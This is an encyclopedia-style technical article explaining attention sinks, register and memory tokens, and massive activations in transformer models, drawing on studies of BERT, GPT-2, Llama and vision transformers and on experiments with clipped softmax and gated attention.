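# Register, memory and attention-sink tokens in transformers

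## Background: attention, softmax and tokens that carry no content

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a sequence of vectors and updates them by repeatedly mixing information between positions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and it now underlies nearly all large language models and many image models. Trained transformers often give a few positions, such as the marker at the start of a text, a full stop or a patch of blank sky, a role out of proportion to the information they carry about the input. Designers sometimes add further positions that correspond to nothing in the input. Researchers call such positions attention sinks, register tokens or memory tokens, depending on where they come from and how the network treats them. Researchers disagree about what the network gains from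 them. One explanation is that the network has more room than it needs and uses the surplus, while another is that the arithmetic of attention requires some token to fill this role.

### How attention works

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model looks up a learned vector for it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the same design to images in the vision transformer. This model cuts an image into square patches, flattens the pixels of each patch and multiplies them by a learned matrix. The network then handles each patch exactly as it would a word. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives 196 tokens.

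Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so the vector becomes the sum of its original value and the output of every layer so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream, a component with nothing useful to contribute for some token should add a vector of zeros. Much of this subject concerns whether a component can do so easily.

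Attention is the component that moves information between tokens. An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and each add their own result to the stream. For every token, a head computes three vectors by multiplying the token's current vector by three learned matrices. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ together determine how strongly $i$ draws on $j$, and the value of $j$ is what $j$ passes on:

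$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j .$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a key. The scaled dot product inside the exponential is the score. The softmax turns scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. When $A_{ij}$ is large, token $i$ "attends to" token $j$. A final learned matrix maps $o_i$ back to the size of the residual stream.

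Most language models generate text from left to right and are trained to predict each next token, so a token must not attend to later ones. A causal mask enforces this by adding $M_{ij}$ to each score before the softmax, with $M_{ij}=-\infty$ when $j>i$ and $0$ otherwise. Since $\exp(-\infty)=0$, all later tokens get zero weight. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, while every later token can attend to it. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's vector is in effect a function of its own starting vector alone. If the first token is always the same marker, its vector is the same for every text. BERT (an early language model that reads in both directions) and vision transformers have no causal mask, so any of their tokens can gather information from all the others.

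### Why the weights must sum to one

Suppose a head compares one query with four keys and all four scores are 0. Each exponential is 1, the total is 4, and every weight is 0.25. The head outputs the average of the four value vectors, even if none of the four tokens is relevant to the query. Lowering all four scores to −10 leaves the weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. No set of scores can make all four weights small, because the weights always sum to 1.

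If we add a fifth key with a score of 6 and a value vector of zeros, its exponential is about 403 and the total is about 407, so it takes 99% of the weight. The other four tokens keep about 0.25% each, and the output shrinks to roughly a hundredth of the earlier average. The head can therefore output almost nothing even though its weights still sum to one. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this sum-to-one constraint as a widely discussed explanation of why attention concentrates on uninformative tokens.

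The example doesn't prove that a head needs such a token, because the four original values might cancel or the output matrix might discard their average. Later proofs establish when a softmax head has no such alternative. The constraint comes from the softmax, not from attention in general. In sigmoid attention, each weight depends only on its own score, and four scores of −10 give four weights of about 0.00005. Gu and colleagues trained language models of up to a billion parameters with unnormalized sigmoid attention, and no sinks emerged.

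### Where the tokens come from

Some tokens without content are part of the data format. In BERT, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) put a [CLS] token at the front of every input and a [SEP] token between paired sentences. [SEP] only marks the boundary. [CLS] is meant for classification tasks, where the classifier reads the final vector at that position as a summary of the whole input. Dosovitskiy and colleagues borrowed this idea and put a learned class token in front of the image patches.

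The BOS ("beginning of sequence") token is the marker from which a language model starts generating. It is often not the first token. As Gu and colleagues describe, developers commonly join all training documents end to end and cut the result into equal chunks, so a chunk can begin in the middle of a sentence. Some models are trained without a BOS token, and developers then use the end-of-text marker in its place.

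Designers add other tokens purely for the network's internal use. In *Memory Transformer*, Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues (2020) put a handful of learned vectors in front of the input and let the ordinary layers process them along with the words. They called these vectors memory tokens and hoped that the model would use them to store information about the whole sequence. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) did much the same with images, but discarded the extra vectors at the output and called them registers. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) explains the name by analogy with a processor's registers, which hold intermediate results. Darcet and colleagues credit the mechanism to *Memory Transformer*, but their aim was to free the image patches that large vision transformers were already using for internal work.

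Such patches are ordinary tokens that the network repurposes during training. They mostly show uniform background, and they are called high-norm patches because their output vectors are roughly ten times longer than the rest. Su and colleagues include initial tokens, strong delimiters such as full stops and newlines, and words with little meaning among the tokens that language models repurpose in a similar way. A network can also repurpose a format token such as [SEP], so we can't infer what a trained network does with it from the designer's reason for adding it.

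An attention sink, by contrast, is any token that receives a large share of attention from many heads, regardless of the input's content. A full stop, a BOS token or a register can all be sinks.

### Measuring sinks and reading vectors

Gu and colleagues turned the definition into a number. For head $h$ in layer $l$, reading a text of $T$ tokens, they average the attention that token $k$ receives from itself and every later token, then count the heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

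$$a_k(l,h)=\frac{A_{kk}+A_{k+1,k}+\dots+A_{Tk}}{T-k+1},\qquad \mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon}=\frac{\text{number of heads }(l,h)\text{ with }a_k(l,h)>\epsilon}{L\,H}.$$

$L$ is the number of layers and $H$ is the number of heads in each layer. The result is the sink rate, usually computed for the first token ($k=1$) with $\epsilon=0.3$. For comparison, a head that spread its attention evenly over all visible tokens would give the first of 64 tokens an average of about 0.07. Using the sink rate, Gu and colleagues found first-token sinks in 99% of the heads of LLaMA3-8B, a language model from Meta, and in 77% of the heads of the older GPT2-XL.

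They acknowledge that no principle fixes the threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is strict and fairly insensitive to text length, and they still hold the length constant in comparisons. The exact value seems to matter little, since *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) repeated its main comparisons at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 and found the same trends. Measuring the wrong position is a bigger risk. In the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, according to *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), the first position is the strongest sink less than 0.1% of the time, so a first-token sink rate would miss nearly all of the strongest sinks.

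The sink rate measures only where attention goes. To study what a token's vector contains, researchers use linear probing. They freeze the trained network, collect its vectors at some position, and train a linear model to predict a property of the input from those vectors alone. If the model predicts well on new inputs, the vectors contain that information in a form that a linear map can extract. Darcet and colleagues probed single patches for the patch's position in the image, its original pixels, and the class of the whole image.

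Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it, or even that training put it there. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran the same probe on BERT's attention and on that of a BERT whose weights were random except for its word and position vectors. They note that such baselines are "surprisingly strong" on other probing tasks.

### Four candidate roles

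To see what a sink could be doing, split a head's output into the sink's share and everything else. With $s$ for the sink's position,

$$o_i = A_{is}\,v_s+\sum_{j\neq s}A_{ij}\,v_j .$$

If the sink is used for **storage**, $v_s$ carries information about the particular input, and tokens that attend to the sink retrieve that information. Darcet and colleagues propose that high-norm patches work this way. A BOS token under a causal mask cannot store information about the input, because it cannot attend to the tokens after it.

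If a head uses the sink as a **no-op**, a way to add almost nothing, $v_s$ is close to zero, as in the five-key example. Clark and colleagues suggested that heads with a specific grammatical function use [SEP] this way, attending to it when that function does not apply.

If the sink supplies a **fixed bias**, $v_s$ is sizeable but nearly the same for every input, so the head adds a learned constant. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) summarizes earlier work that takes this view of massive activations, which are a few coordinates of a token's vector that grow to extreme values, typically at the first token or at delimiters. Gu and colleagues also use the term "bias", but for a key that absorbs attention while its value contributes little, which counts as a no-op here.

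The sink may also act as a **limit on mixing**, because weight that goes to it does not go into averaging the other tokens. Vaswani and colleagues noted that averaging reduces attention's effective resolution. Over many layers, it could also leave all the token vectors nearly alike. A near-zero $v_s$ suits both this role and a no-op. A no-op spares one token an irrelevant update from one head, while a limit on mixing protects differences between tokens across the depth of the network.

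In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used two toy tasks to show that similar attention patterns can come from different computations. In the first, they trained a single head to copy some random vectors and output zero for others, and it learned a sink with a value vector near zero. In the second, they trained a two-layer model to add a rotated copy of one chosen token to every position. Attention again converged on one token, but its value vector was about as long as the other tokens' value vectors.

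The roles predict different results when researchers interfere with the token.

| Role | Remove the token | Replace its value vector with an average over many inputs | Make the role unnecessary by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Information about the whole input goes missing | Damage, since an average says nothing about this input | With a separate store, ordinary tokens stop serving as one |
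| No-op | Idle heads add unwanted averages | Almost no change; zeros work equally well | With a gate that can shut off a head, or weights free to sum to less than one, the sink disappears at no cost |
| Limit on mixing | Token vectors become more alike, above all in deep models and long inputs | Almost no change while the attention weights stay put | With fewer layers, shorter inputs or another brake on averaging, the sink weakens |
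| Fixed bias | Later layers miss a constant they rely on | Almost no change, but zeros do harm | With an explicit learned bias, the sink or its massive activation does not form |

Removing the token does damage in every row, so a drop in performance after removal is very weak evidence about its role. Replacing its value vector is more informative. An average value does harm only if the token stores information, while zeros do harm if it stores information or supplies a fixed bias. It is harder to tell whether a sink acts as a no-op or limits mixing. A gate that shuts off a head's output also stops that head from mixing anything, so both accounts predict that gates make sinks disappear. Experiments that vary depth or text length distinguish the two better. A network may also contain several kinds of sink at once. Fesser and colleagues found sinks with near-zero value vectors and sinks with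 substantial ones in the same vision transformer.

### Spare capacity and architectural necessity

Spare capacity means heads, positions or dimensions that the network could lose or reuse with little harm to its performance. For example, a patch of sky surrounded by more sky is largely redundant because its neighbours hold nearly the same information. An architectural necessity is a need created by the design, which any well-trained network of that design must meet. Both can apply to the same token. The softmax may force a head to have a null destination for its attention, and the network may use a redundant patch for this because that patch has spare capacity.

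A trained model can depend on tokens that it could have learned to do without. Burtsev and colleagues trained a translation model with ten memory tokens, and it scored 25.07 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. When they removed the tokens at test time, the score fell to 11.75, but a model trained without memory tokens from the start scored 24.65.

Whether a model needs memory tokens also depends on its architecture. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, trained a small network that applies one block repeatedly to solve hard Sudoku puzzles. It solved 2.5% of the puzzles without memory tokens and 57.4% with eight. He notes that other recursive networks solve such puzzles without memory tokens, so his experiments show only that this architecture needs them.

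### What each kind of evidence can settle

Studying trained models can show that a pattern exists and how common it is. It can also rule out some roles for a token. For example, a BOS token cannot store information about the rest of the sequence, because the causal mask prevents it from attending to later tokens. But attention maps alone are not enough to determine which of the remaining roles a token plays.

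Interventions on a trained model show what the token does in that model. As the translation scores show, they cannot establish that a network trained without the token would perform worse. They can also overstate the harm of removing it, because the model was never trained to run without it. A null result is therefore more informative. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* reports that interfering with the strongest sinks did not degrade image quality, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every sink is essential.

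Only a proof can establish necessity outright, and it does so for a precisely stated task and architecture. Experiments are still needed to determine whether the heads of a real language model face that task.

The most direct way to test whether a model needs an attention sink is to train matched models that differ in one design choice, then check whether the sink still forms and whether performance suffers. This takes a lot of compute, so the models tend to be small. Most of the training runs by Gu and colleagues used models with about 60 million parameters. Counting sinks alone can also mislead, because after a redesign another part of the network may serve the same function.

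Some architectures, including many with sparse attention, make a few special tokens the only route between distant positions, so those tokens must carry information. Such models show how much a few vectors can hold and pass on, but they are weak evidence about ordinary transformers, where information can also move directly between any two tokens.

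## What BERT's attention to [CLS] and [SEP] showed

Su and colleagues recount that researchers found heavy attention to tokens without content in BERT in 2019, well before large language models made attention sinks a research topic. BERT was convenient to study because its base version has only 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers, and every input contains the same two format tokens, [CLS] and [SEP].

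### Which tokens the heads attended to

Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base. Each passage held two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens, with a [SEP] after each paragraph. Heads in the early layers attended heavily to [CLS], heads in the middle layers to [SEP], and heads in the deepest layers to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. Evenly spread attention would have given the two [SEP] tokens in a 128-token passage 1/64 of the total, or under 2%. A second BERT, trained on text without capital letters, showed a similar pattern, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Clark and colleagues point out that [CLS] and [SEP] are present in every input and that BERT's training, which hides some words for the model to predict, never hides these two. Full stops and commas are the most common tokens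 after "the".

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted about 400 attention maps by hand into five patterns. In 30% of the maps they saw vertical stripes, which appear when nearly every token attends to the same one or two positions. They had expected some stripes to fall on nouns, subjects or negations, at least in models fine-tuned for tasks where such words matter. Across seven tasks, a few heads attended to these words more than before fine-tuning, but that attention was negligible compared with what [CLS] and [SEP] received. *What are you sinking?* (2025) later found the same division by depth in BERT and in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative, with early layers specializing in the opening token and middle and late layers in the closing one.

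The pattern also appears without a separator. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, studied the small GPT-2, which reads from left to right. On average, 57% of its attention went to the first token, and in some heads more than 97% did. They called this "null attention", suggested that attention goes there by default when nothing else is relevant to the head, and left it out of the rest of their analysis. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a similar figure, 52%, for the medium-sized GPT-2.

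### Does attention to [SEP] do anything?

Clark and colleagues first tested whether [SEP] stores a summary of its paragraph for other tokens to read, and their results make this unlikely. To collect a summary, [SEP] should attend broadly to the paragraph, but over 90% of its attention went to itself and the other [SEP]. [CLS] did attend broadly in the last layer, where BERT uses its vector to judge whether the second paragraph follows the first. The test is not conclusive, because the remaining attention from [SEP] could still add up over several layers.

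Clark and colleagues suggested instead that attention to [SEP] acts as a no-op, based on the behaviour of individual heads. In the tenth head of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, and the head picks out the right verb 86.8% of the time. Words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP] in this head.

To test this, they measured how much BERT's training loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change if a single attention weight changed slightly. Since a head's output is $o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, this gradient is

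$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j .$$

Starting in layer 5, attention to [SEP] becomes high and the gradient of the loss with respect to that attention becomes very small. A value vector close to zero would produce this result, but so would a longer vector pointing in a direction that doesn't affect the loss.

The gradient measures the effect of changing one attention weight while the others stay fixed. In practice, any weight taken from [SEP] must go to other tokens, whose value vectors may matter a great deal. The test therefore indicates that [SEP] delivers nothing important, but the head may still need it as a place to put attention. Fesser and colleagues later tested these two roles separately in vision transformers. Setting the value vectors of no-op sinks to zero barely changed the final patch vectors, but blocking attention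 to the same sinks, or giving them ordinary value vectors, changed the patch vectors substantially.

Kovaleva and colleagues used a cruder intervention, replacing a head's learned attention weights with equal weights for all tokens. On every task, doing this to some heads improved the score, by up to 1.2 percentage points, and doing it to the whole first layer improved one task's score by 3.2 points. These are the best results among many heads and layers on the same validation data, so chance probably inflates them. But on two tasks, disabling a random head in this way also helped on average, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had more heads than they needed. The experiment is less informative about [SEP], because a head with equal weights still adds an average of all the value vectors.

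### Why the length of the value vector matters

Clark and colleagues had inferred a no-op without looking at what [SEP] passes on. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured it directly. A head first averages the value vectors and then multiplies the result by its output matrix $W^O$. Because matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, one can apply $W^O$ to each token separately:

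$$\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}v_j\Big)W^O=\sum_j A_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x_j)=v_jW^O .$$

The head's output is now a sum of vectors $A_{ij}f(x_j)$, one per token. The size of token $j$'s contribution is $\|A_{ij}f(x_j)\|=A_{ij}\|f(x_j)\|$, the attention weight times the length of the transformed vector. For example, if a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.8 and a verb a weight of 0.2, and their transformed vectors have lengths 0.5 and 4, the contributions have sizes 0.4 and 0.8. The verb contributes twice as much as [SEP] despite having a quarter of the weight.

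Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT-base, using Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia data. The large shares of attention on [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation mostly disappeared. For [SEP], attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so its vector tended to be shortest in the heads that attended to it most. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. The shortening comes mainly from the learned matrices, since the vectors entering the heads vary much less in length.

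A short vector is hard to reconcile with storage or a sizeable fixed bias, at least in the heads where weight and length cancel. The remaining explanations are a no-op and a limit on mixing. The short vector doesn't explain why training produced this arrangement. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT shortens the vectors of frequent words in general. A word's frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with its vector length and at only 0.06 with its attention weight. Perhaps training first shortened [SEP]'s vector because [SEP] is common and uninformative, and idle heads then began attending to it. Or idle heads may have attended to [SEP] first, and training then shortened its vector as a result. We can't determine which happened from measurements on a finished network.

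### How an idle head could create outliers

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, found the same behaviour through an engineering problem in quantization, which saves memory and energy by storing numbers with few bits. Eight bits allow 256 levels over the whole range of values. If all activations lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.008 apart. A single activation of 735 widens the gap to about 2.9, and nearly all the ordinary values round to the same level.

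Bondarenko and colleagues looked for such outliers in layers 10 and 11 of a fine-tuned BERT-base, in the output of the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. They found outliers in only 7 of the 768 coordinates, and over 97% of these outliers were at [SEP], full stops or commas. The attention head they matched to the worst coordinate put almost all its attention on these same tokens, which had small value vectors. The matching is loose, because a head's learned matrices can use every coordinate. They saw a similar pattern on background patches in a small vision transformer, though the value vectors there were not as close to zero.

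They explain the outliers as a by-product of attention heads learning to do nothing. When a head has nothing to add to a token, training moves its attention to common tokens with small value vectors. The other tokens must then receive almost no weight, which requires a large gap between their scores and those of the common tokens. With one sink and 127 other tokens of equal score, a gap of 9.4 leaves the others 1% of the attention in total, and a gap of 11.8 leaves them 0.1%. Layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard spread, makes such gaps harder to produce. The feed-forward network in the previous layer must therefore produce an enormous coordinate for it to stand out after rescaling. Because no finite gap brings a softmax weight to exactly zero, the gradient keeps pushing the outliers up for as long as training lasts.

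### Two ways to do nothing without a sink

If this account is right, a head with an easier way to do nothing should not need outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues trained models with two alternatives. **Clipped softmax** stretches the weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the excess:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big),\qquad \zeta\ge 1,\ \gamma\le 0 .$$

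With $\zeta=1$ and $\gamma=-0.025$, the setting used for the BERT result, every attention weight below about 0.024 becomes exactly zero and passes back no gradient. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each a weight of about 0.008. All of these weights become zero, so the head outputs zero without a sink.

**Gated attention** keeps the softmax but multiplies the head's output for each token by a number between 0 and 1, which a tiny learned network computes from that token's vector. In its simplest form, the gate adds less than 0.009% to BERT's size. Later teams have used gates in large language models.

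The results below are for a vision transformer with 22 million parameters and two language models, BERT-base and the 125-million-parameter version of OPT. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Model and measure | Version | Full precision | Largest activation | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, perplexity | Standard | 4.49 | 735 | 1294 |
| | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
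| | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT, perplexity | Standard | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| | Standard, extra weight decay | 15.96 | 87.7 | 39.46 |
| | Clipped softmax, extra weight decay | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
| | Gated, extra weight decay | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |
| Vision transformer, accuracy (%) | Standard | 80.75 | 359 | 69.24 |
| | Standard, extra normalization | 80.98 | 81.1 | 79.62 |
| | Clipped softmax, extra normalization | 80.89 | 73.7 | 79.77 |
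| | Gated, extra normalization | 81.01 | 79.8 | 79.82 |

The BERT results are the clearest support. Both remedies shrink the outliers by more than a factor of ten, and the model predicts at least as well as before. In OPT, only the gate works. It also helps in larger OPT models, but closes less of the gap between 8-bit and full-precision performance. With 1.3 billion parameters, the gate cut the largest activation from 428 to 67 and the 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 30, still well above the full-precision perplexity of about 12.

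The vision result is weaker than it first appears. In the main comparison, the remedied models also have an extra normalization step after the patches enter the network, which the standard model lacks. That step alone accounts for nearly all the improvement, although it gives heads no new way to do nothing. The remedies still raised 8-bit accuracy to about 79% without it, so idle heads may be one cause of these outliers but are hardly the only one.

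Clipping also lowers performance after fine-tuning, which pretraining scores don't measure. Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, fine-tuned both kinds of BERT on a standard set of language tasks. The standard model averaged 81.7 and the clipped one 68.1. They attribute the drop to text length. Before clipping, the stretched weights add up to $\zeta+(T-1)\gamma$ for a text of $T$ tokens, so the scale of a model's attention changes when the text is longer or shorter than those it was trained on. Spreading attention evenly over 20 tokens gives each a weight of 0.05, which is too large to be clipped to zero. A head that had learned to do nothing by spreading its attention thinly would therefore start adding an average again. When Liao and Monz held the sum constant across lengths, the score rose only to 73.8. In OPT, where each token attends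 to a different number of earlier tokens, the same correction made clipping work in the small model but not in one with 350 million parameters.

The cause of the outliers is still in dispute. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) links them to normalization layers and proposes a transformer block without the standard ones. According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), others have examined Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the source. Its own models keep both Adam and normalization but still train with much smaller activations once other components do the rescaling that the outliers did. Outliers and sinks also need to be measured separately. Bondarenko and colleagues counted outliers, and their experiments do not establish how much attention [SEP] still receives once a head has a gate. Fesser and colleagues counted sinks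 in vision transformers and found that gating eliminated those with near-zero value vectors but increased the number that pass on a substantial shared vector.

### Reading attention maps as explanations

An attention map shows a head's weights, which in BERT can be a poor guide to what the head contributes. Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it scales gives a better guide, including on a task where the right answers are known independently. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to guess which German word each English word came from. In the best layer, the error rate fell from 29.8% with weights alone to 25.0% with weights times lengths. The weights alone often pointed to the end-of-sentence token, which had a short vector, as [SEP] does in BERT.

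Even a length-corrected attention map overstates how much attention changes a token, because the layer adds the head's output to the token's existing vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) calculated what share of each BERT-base token's update comes from other tokens in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. The share was 97.1% using plain attention weights and 85.2% using length-corrected weights. It fell to 22.3% when they included the token's existing vector, and to 18.8% when they also included layer normalization.

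The attention map of a deep layer is also ambiguous because the vector at each position already mixes information from several tokens. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) traces the contributions in each head back to the original input tokens. In the resulting maps, the vertical stripes over [CLS] and [SEP] fade, and so do the diagonal lines of heads that attend to neighbouring words. The blocks formed by attention within a sentence remain visible in the first four layers.

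## What is observed in language models: first-token sinks and massive activations

In 2019, Vig and Belinkov disregarded GPT-2's attention to the first token because nothing useful seemed to depend on it. In 2023, researchers found that much larger language models can fail when the first token is missing.

### The streaming cache that failed

A language model that generates text saves the key and value vectors of every token it has processed, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This cache grows with the text. One way to limit it is to keep only the vectors of the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens of the book and the latest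 1,020.

Replacing the opening words with four line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so the words themselves hardly mattered. A slower method recomputes all keys and values from only the recent text for each new token. It also predicts well, even though its input doesn't include the start of the book.

Xiao and colleagues traced the failure to the softmax. Above the first two layers of Llama-2-7B, heads attend heavily to the first token. If a head gives that token 90% of its weight, deleting it makes every other token's weight, and so its contribution to the head's output, ten times larger. Xiao and colleagues named such heavily attended tokens attention sinks. They propose that models learn to put unneeded attention on the first tokens because nearly all later tokens can attend to them.

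They recommend keeping four initial tokens, but only one of the four models in their comparison needed more than one:

| Initial tokens kept | Llama-2-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,359.95 | 460.29 | 21.62 | 17.90 |
| 1 | 11.88 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 12.12 |
| 2 | 10.51 | 15.00 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 8 | 9.54 | 14.98 | 12.02 | 12.12 |

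The damage also varies, from a moderate loss in Falcon to total collapse in Llama. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models spread the role over several tokens when their training texts don't all begin with the same token. But they describe the training texts of all four models this way, so the suggestion doesn't explain why one token is enough for three of them.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that sink tokens carry massive activations. They roughly define an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median.

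| Model | Largest activation | Median | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | First token; first full stop or newline |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | First token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | First token, delimiters, some words such as "and" and "of" |

In Llama-2-7B, massive activations always occur in the same two coordinates, 1415 and 2533. A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations per layer in this model, and at most four of them are massive. Their values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, about 6% of the mean, while an activation of median size averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. In Llama-2-13B, the standard deviation of the largest activation was about 1% of its mean.

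Massive activations appear abruptly. In Llama-2-7B, they are absent after layer 1, present after layer 2 and nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. From layer 3 onwards, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations. The attention scores for these tokens are slightly positive, while most other scores are negative.

Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as fixed biases, because setting them to zero ruins the model but setting them to their average value does almost no harm. They suggest that models place these constants on the first token because every text has one, and on delimiters because overwriting a full stop loses little information. This argument from spare capacity concerns only where the constants go, not whether the model needs them.

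### How the first token becomes a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process through trained Llama and Qwen models. Because the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, the attention layer mixes nothing into it. If $h$ is the token's normalized vector, written as a row, the layer adds

$$\sum_{\text{heads}} h\,W_V W_O = h\,W_{VO},$$

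which is the same linear map for every text. In trained models, this map turns the vectors of nearly all tokens towards one particular direction, $s$.

An early feed-forward network then amplifies that direction. In these models, a feed-forward network computes two linear functions of its input, passes one of them through a smooth gate and multiplies the two together, so its output can grow with the square of its input. For the few coordinates $k$ that become massive in Llama-2-7B, the output is roughly

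$$F(h)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is very large and $s$ is nearly the same for all of them. The squaring makes the network highly selective. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with $s$. A vector with a cosine of 1/2 projects 32 times further onto $s$, and its output is about 1,000 times larger. Because the coordinates share one trigger direction, they spike together and in fixed proportions.

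The spike persists because each layer adds to the residual stream, and what later layers add to these coordinates is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the spike by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

In between, normalization turns the spiking vector into a nearly constant one. Before each attention layer, the model divides a token's vector by its length and multiplies it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. In Llama-2-7B, the two massive coordinates average 2,557 and −1,507, which gives the vector a length of about 2,970. With $d=4{,}096$, normalization reduces these coordinates to about 55 and −33, and an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 to 0.004. The attention layer's input then contains almost nothing specific to the token and is nearly the same for every spiking token. After the spike,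 the cosine similarity between different spiking tokens approaches 1.

A near-constant vector produces a near-constant key. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the sink gets the highest score whatever the text. In other heads, the queries are about equally close to both kinds of key, and no sink forms. The spike therefore gives every head a fixed target, and each head's learned matrices determine whether it attends there.

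Almost any token spikes when it comes first in a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the vocabularies of seven models at the first position, and the share of items that spiked ranged from 98.4% in Qwen2.5-7B to 99.9% in Qwen3-8B. Most of the items that didn't spike were rare characters from scripts that the training data barely covered, and their vectors were still close to their initial values. The items that spiked at the first position rarely did so later in a text. This result also explains why recomputing the cache from recent text works, because whichever token now comes first becomes the new sink.

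Researchers disagree about the details of the amplification. The squared formula assumes that the gate leaves its input almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found this to be approximately true in only one of six models. They propose that a single input coordinate (number 894 in Llama-3.2-1B) triggers the spike. In one random five-token text, this coordinate had a value of 8.8 for the first token and at most about 1 for the others. When they fed the network random vectors, the output had massive activations if the largest value was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in coordinate 0 or 1742.

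Mao and colleagues also prove that the output grows with the square of any one input coordinate once that coordinate is large enough, unless the relevant weights are zero. Their account therefore still involves squaring, with a single coordinate as a simple kind of trigger direction. The normalization step before the feed-forward network can also contribute. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that this step in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B enlarges the first token's vector far more than the others, because that vector is concentrated in coordinates with large learned scaling factors.

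### What distinguishes position zero

If this account is right, the first token stands out because attention mixes nothing into it, and its position number should matter little. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* tested this prediction in five models that encode a token's position by rotating its query and key by an angle that depends on that position. Giving the first token's key the rotation of a random later position lowered the sink rate in Llama-2-7B only from 93.1% to 92.7%. But forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself raised the sink rate at that token from 0.7% to 84% in the same model. The rate rose from nearly zero to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, 51% in Qwen2-7B and 47% in Pythia-1B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B.

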